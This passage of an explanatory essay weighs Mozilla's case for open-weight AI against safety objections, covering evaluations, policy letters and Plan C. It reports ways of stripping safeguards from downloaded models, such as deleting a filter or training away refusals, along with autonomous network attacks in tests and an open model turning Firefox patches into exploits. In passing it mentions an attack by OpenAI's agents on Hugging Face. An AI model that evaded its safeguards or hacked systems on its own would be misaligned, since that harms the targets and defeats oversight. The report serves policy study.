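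The government relented in stages. In late June it allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos again, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, and it lifted the controls on 30 June, the day after Surman's essay appeared. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates the return of general access to 1 July. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

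The episode supports Surman's point about dependence. A foreign business that had built on Fable 5 lost it overnight and had no recourse. Had it been running an open-weight model on its own computers, no order to the developer could have switched that copy off. (AI safety advocates regard the ability to withdraw a dangerous model as a reason to keep it closed.)

But the episode is poor evidence for Mozilla's original complaint about the power of companies, because a government used its power against a company, one of those Mozilla had named in 2023 for its ties to Google and Amazon. Open weights only partly protect users from such a government, which could forbid the developer to publish its next model or restrict the chips needed to run the current one.

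### Does openness disperse power?

Widder and colleagues think that openness alone cannot spread power. A start-up that downloads a model still needs specialised chips to run it for many customers, and it usually rents them from a large technology company. Running a model can take more computing than training it. By one rough estimate that they cite, ChatGPT used more computing every week than it took to train GPT-4. Companies that release open tools also gain from them. Google designed TensorFlow, its free software for building AI, to work smoothly with the chips in its own cloud. Meta can easily absorb improvements that outsiders make with PyTorch, which it created and still funds.

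The paper criticizes Mozilla among others, citing the announcement of Mozilla.ai as an example of treating openness as a remedy for concentrated power. Surman evidently accepted some of the criticism, because the passage on openness as a "facade" in his Senate submission links to the paper. It describes openness as necessary but not sufficient for a level playing field. In January 2026 Mozilla wrote that computing "remains the choke point" and suggested shared and publicly controlled computing as ways around it, but did not say who would pay for enough of it.

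Mozilla's own research allows a rough test of whether its proposal would spread power. Mozilla (2026) announced in July that open models carried roughly a third of real-world AI use but earned only 4% of the revenue. On those figures, closed models earn about 12 times as much for each unit of use. Part of that gap supports Mozilla's argument, because users are getting capable AI cheaply. However, a company that earns little from its models will struggle to pay for the next training run, so it must rely on a government or on a parent company with other income. Users who run open models themselves still pay somebody for the hardware.

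The same announcement reports a survey of more than 950 developers. It found that 79% used open models, but only 51% had put them into production (a live product or service), compared with 63% for closed models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the September edition of the full study, attributes the gap to poor tooling rather than weak models. Its data support this in part. Only 17% of developers complained that open models performed too poorly, and those who had given up on open models mostly named operational problems. But the most common complaint overall, at 27%, was the high cost of infrastructure or computing, as Widder and colleagues would have predicted.

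Mozilla also examined 16 notable open releases and found that none published the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for. Outsiders can run and modify these models but cannot fully check what went into them. A public consortium in Switzerland has shown that fuller openness is possible by releasing a national model with its weights, data and training code. But the releases that matter most in the market allow only part of the inspection that Mozilla promised in 2023.

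The best evidence that open models spread power is how close they have come to the leading closed models. On 1 September the best open model trailed the best closed one by three points on a widely used index of capability and cost 60% as much. Mozilla estimated the lag at about four months. Customers therefore have an alternative, which limits what the leading companies can charge or demand. In August eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, had open weights. OpenRouter's rankings cover only its own traffic, so they may not hold for the wider market. Seven of the eight came from Chinese developers, which is awkward for Surman, who wants a future outside both Silicon Valley and China's laboratories. A business that downloads a Chinese model owns its copy but depends on a few Chinese companies for newer versions.

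On this evidence, openness has spread the power to use and adapt AI much further than the power to build it. Building AI depends mainly on computing capacity and money. To spread that power, Mozilla relies on competition policy and public investment, the parts of its programme it has worked out least.

### What Mozilla stands to gain

Mozilla invests in open AI through Mozilla Ventures and also develops products for it. Mozilla.ai is building a toolkit that connects the scattered pieces of open AI, and the Mozilla Data Collective runs a marketplace for licensed training data. Mozilla concludes that tooling holds open models back, which is the problem its own toolkit is meant to solve, so that diagnosis warrants more caution than the survey figures behind it.

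Mozilla's largest source of income is its search agreement with Google, which gives it a financial reason to go easier on Google. This dependence does illustrate the critics' point, because Mozilla has promoted openness for 25 years and still relies largely on payments from one giant company.

These interests matter most where Mozilla is the only source for a claim. Mozilla admits that computing remains a choke point and that none of the 16 releases meets the full definition of open source. These admissions are more credible because Mozilla would benefit if they were untrue.

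## How do AI safety advocates answer the case for open models?

AI safety advocates object to the open release of the most capable models because nobody can switch off a downloaded model if it turns out to be dangerous. This is also why a business that runs a downloaded model need not fear that the developer or a government will switch it off.

### Why a model is harder to fix than a browser

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues set out this objection at length in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. One co-author, Markus Anderljung, also led the 2023 paper on licensing. They accept that open source has been good for software and for most AI so far, but argue that some models likely to arrive soon will be too dangerous to release openly, "at least initially".

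Developers try to prevent misuse partly by adding filters that block certain requests or outputs and by training the model to refuse. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filters. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could remove its filter by deleting a single line of code. People with the weights can also train the model to stop refusing, or to get better at something harmful. A company that sells such training through its own service can inspect the data that customers send, but the developer of an open model can't see what data others train it on. Cost is also a weak barrier to misuse. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but only about $4 an hour to run.

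Mozilla's Joint Statement defends open models on the grounds that public scrutiny made earlier technology safer. Seger and colleagues think the comparison with open-source software fails. Attackers would probably find many software flaws anyway, so they learn little from published code. A patch usually removes a software flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch to users. With a large AI model, researchers often can't find the source of a fault, and their fixes tend to be partial. A browser update also protects the person who installs it, but a safety update to a model usually removes some ability, so anyone who wants that ability will keep the old copy.

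The last point is the strongest, because better engineering would not change it. The other differences between open-source software and open models are matters of degree. Seger and colleagues admit that people who build on open-source software often fail to install patches, and nobody can recall old copies of a program either. Closed weights can also leak. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone leaked the weights within a week. Seger and colleagues call their conclusion about attack and defence tentative, and they thought the models of 2023 arguably did not pose the most extreme dangers.

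Both sides cite what appears to be the same experiment, which exposed a weakness in closed chatbots. Surman counted it as a benefit of inspection, while Seger and colleagues count it as a danger because access to the weights helped the researchers produce unlimited attacks automatically. Which reading is right depends on whether developers can repair such a weakness, and how quickly.

Instead of open release, Seger and colleagues suggest releasing a model in stages, giving independently chosen auditors private access to it, and paying outsiders who report dangerous behaviour. These measures could provide much of the inspection that Mozilla wants, but people who built on the model would still depend on the developer, who could withdraw it.

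Developers could also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that users have less to unlock. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried this with open models that work on proteins. In October 2026 AISI reported that the filtering was effective, but that a determined user might undo it with further training.

### Mozilla's test of marginal risk

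Mozilla responds by asking how much danger an open release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible. In March 2024 it joined the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, in a letter to the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, whose department was consulting on open models. As Mozilla (2024) summarises it, the nearly 50 signatories wanted the department to consider this added danger, known as marginal risk. They cited Stanford and Princeton research that emphasised how little evidence there was of new risks from open models. They also wanted rules to focus more on how AI is used than on the publication of models. Mozilla then argued in its own submission that openness helps competition, science and independent scrutiny.

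In its post about the letter, Mozilla made a harsher accusation than Surman and François had in 2023. It said prominent AI companies cite fears of misuse to justify secrecy, and that their arguments conceal "a clear agenda to stifle competition and limit oversight". The post doesn't name the companies or give evidence of their motives.

The test itself is sound. Suppose a criminal with ordinary tools has a 5% chance of breaking into a certain company's network, and an open model would raise the chance to 6%. The marginal risk is one percentage point, so banning the model would achieve little. Then suppose a much stronger model could raise the chance to 40%, but its developer keeps it closed and blocks most harmful requests, so the criminal's chance rises only to 10%. Opening that model would add 30 percentage points to the risk.

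The open models of 2024 could therefore pass this test even if those of 2027 fail it. The result also depends on how well closed developers' safeguards work. If the safeguards are easy to evade, a criminal can already get most of the benefit from closed models, and an open release adds little risk. As the safeguards improve, the added risk of an open release grows.

A regulator who applies the test to one release at a time can still underestimate the risk. If one published model has already raised the risk posed by the criminal from 5% to 38%, a second model that raises it to 40% adds only two points. Every release after the first looks nearly harmless, even though all the releases together have raised the risk by 35 points. A better test would compare a world in which developers publish models of that strength with one in which they don't.

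Safety advocates use much the same marginal-risk reasoning. Seger and colleagues ask whether an attacker could have obtained the relevant knowledge without the publication. The two sides disagree mainly about the result, and in one area the evidence against open models is already strong. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the researcher Stephen Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation's observation that people who make sexual abuse images of children prefer open models because they can run them offline, where nobody moderates the output. This is the kind of present harm that Mozilla has always asked governments to attend to.

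### What the hacking tests found

Evaluators have measured hacking more closely than any other danger. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, and longer attacks on simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

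The open models did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a gap that had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, and the testers just asked again. AISI concluded that openly releasing a model with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It also listed benefits of open weights, including safety research that requires them.

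Epoch AI, a research group, finds that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability, the same figure Mozilla gives in its report on open-source AI. For hacking alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months as of October. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model for hacking at its release, but "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". The four-month figure therefore probably understates how much time defenders have.

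Closed models then advanced again. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two closed OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. The network had stronger defences than the earlier ones, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50 in computing.

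AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results are closer to what anyone could do if OpenAI published the weights than to what an ordinary OpenAI customer can do. If open models keep trailing by four to seven months, one with similar abilities could be available for download by the middle of 2027. That date is an extrapolation, and AISI had warned in July that the lag it measured did not predict whether open models would match the latest jumps.

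### Firefox and the Mythos model

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. Mozilla was one of those defenders. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it argued that a public release would be irresponsible before software makers had a chance to find and patch flaws, according to Privacy Guides' *Mozilla Used Mythos to Fix 271 Firefox Bugs* (2026). Anthropic gave selected organisations early access through Project Glasswing.

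Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* confirms that the model found 271 of the security bugs fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high-severity, meaning that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. An attacker would usually have to combine several such bugs to take over the browser. Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

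This is good evidence for gated access. A company held back a dangerous tool but lent it to people who maintain widely used software, so they could fix that software before attackers had anything as good. The episode also complicates Mozilla's case for inspection. A closed model helped find the bugs Mozilla described, including one that was 15 years old and another that was 20, even though Firefox's code had been public all that time.

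But Mozilla could use Mythos only because Anthropic let it, and by June the American government had shown that it could cut off such access. Mozilla is also unusually well staffed, and more than 100 people contributed code to the repairs. A volunteer project may not be invited, and could not have kept up with the fixes if it had been. Mozilla also had useful results without the restricted model. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had already found 22 security flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla says publicly available models found serious bugs before Mythos arrived.

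Firefox also illustrates a risk of open models. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users. Publishing a fix for open-source software has always revealed something about the flaw, but attackers used to need skill and time to exploit it. A closed model might be able to do the same, but its developer could at least detect the attempt and ban the user.

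### The letter of July 2026

The dispute over open weights reached the highest levels of the US government after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered acting against open models. One option was to sanction Chinese laboratories accused of improper distillation, or training a model on the outputs of another company's model.

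On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies answered with *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the joint letter that Mozilla also signed. Google and OpenAI added their names over the following weekend. The letter had 235 signatories by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

The signatories concede more than those of the 2023 Joint Statement, who replied that proprietary technology carries the same risks. The new letter calls the risks of open weights "real and distinct", because the weights leave the developer's control and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Safety advocates start from the same premise, but the signatories reject the conclusion that governments should prohibit open weights, since attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability. They also want protections "tied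 to real and demonstrated harms", a principle that is reasonable for a product its maker can recall but much weaker for open weights, which stay in circulation after the harm.

Hugging Face's experience supports their argument about defence, since it had needed an open model that same month to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic who thinks people overstate this argument. He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

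Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a statement published by the company that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He wrote that banning American companies from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competitors but would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He accepted the letter's argument that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where an attack might need only common materials while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute.

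Amodei proposes mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The tests would assess marginal risk by determining whether openness makes a given model more dangerous. The proposal would also recreate part of what Surman objected to in 2023. If a model fails, a closed developer can add monitoring and try again, but an open developer may have to keep the weights private. By contrast, the testing framework that the White House settled on in August is voluntary and reportedly exempts American open models.

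This line-up refutes the simple version of the story of incumbents against openness, in which the leading companies stand together against open developers. OpenAI and Google signed, and so did Nvidia and Microsoft, which are also incumbents. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that a company's position tends to follow its revenue. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that only they hold.

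OpenAI could sign the letter, however, and still lobby for rules that suit it. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, was among the critics who said the resulting scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture. OpenAI said it supported open source within a national framework, but hadn't explained how the framework would work.

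Anthropic's refusal to sign is poor evidence about its motives, because both its interests and its stated beliefs about open models would lead it to refuse. Its record on rules that would apply to itself is more informative. In Massachusetts, it endorsed a bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions.

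### Safety advocates who fear concentrated power

Some of the people Mozilla argues with share its worry about concentrated power. Seger and colleagues list distributing control over AI as an advantage of open source, and they recommend democratic oversight of decisions about AI. Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will use AI to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Mozilla, by contrast, was mainly worried about companies in 2023.

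The blogger Scott Alexander, who has long warned about extinction risk, comes closer to Mozilla's position. He writes in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, that open weights could determine whether people enter an age of advanced AI as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". He says most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral about open models, and he knows of none that makes opposing them central to its work.

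Alexander doesn't want to campaign for a ban on open models. He expects them to stay about six months behind closed ones, so the developers of closed models would meet a new danger first and have time to prepare. He also expects criminals to cause small disasters before large ones, and governments to react strongly to the first. He therefore thinks safety advocates should save their political influence for preventing a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would try to give no warning. He admits that there may be no small disaster before a terrible one, because biological attacks are so rare and AI is improving so fast.

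The irreversibility argument also applies to waiting for a warning before restricting open models. A government that bans open weights after the first disaster can stop the next release, but it can't recall the model that caused the disaster or any other model already in circulation. Waiting is safe only if the models published by then can't cause a much worse disaster.

Among people who take extinction risk seriously, the sharper disagreement is about the frontier companies. Some would slow or halt frontier development and leave open models alone for now because they trail behind. Others want the most careful companies to stay ahead. Alexander defends a version of the second view called Plan C, which Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes and attacks in *Contra Scott on SURA*. (SURA, or "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is the idea that employees who think their AI company is reckless should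 resign and warn the public.) Under Plan C, safety-minded companies race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together and work on making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up.

Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objects that this is no different from crude nationalism about AI. In both cases a group decides that it is the good side and must therefore build the dangerous technology first. He cites a principle Alexander once defended, that people should fight with methods that favour whoever is right, such as honest debate. Racing, he argues, works equally well for anyone, and every racer believes his intentions are good. Buterin holds these views with only "medium confidence", and says he has sympathy for open-weight laboratories in China and elsewhere.

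A defender of Plan C would answer that if the careful companies stop, careless ones will build powerful AI first, and the careful companies' principles won't make it safe. This is a serious reply, but the plan needs a long lead, and the measured lead over open models is only four to seven months. Rival closed companies may be even closer. During those months, a few executives would also control the most powerful technology in the world and decide for everyone else when it was safe to release. Mozilla's complaint about concentrated power applies more strongly to that arrangement than to a licence.
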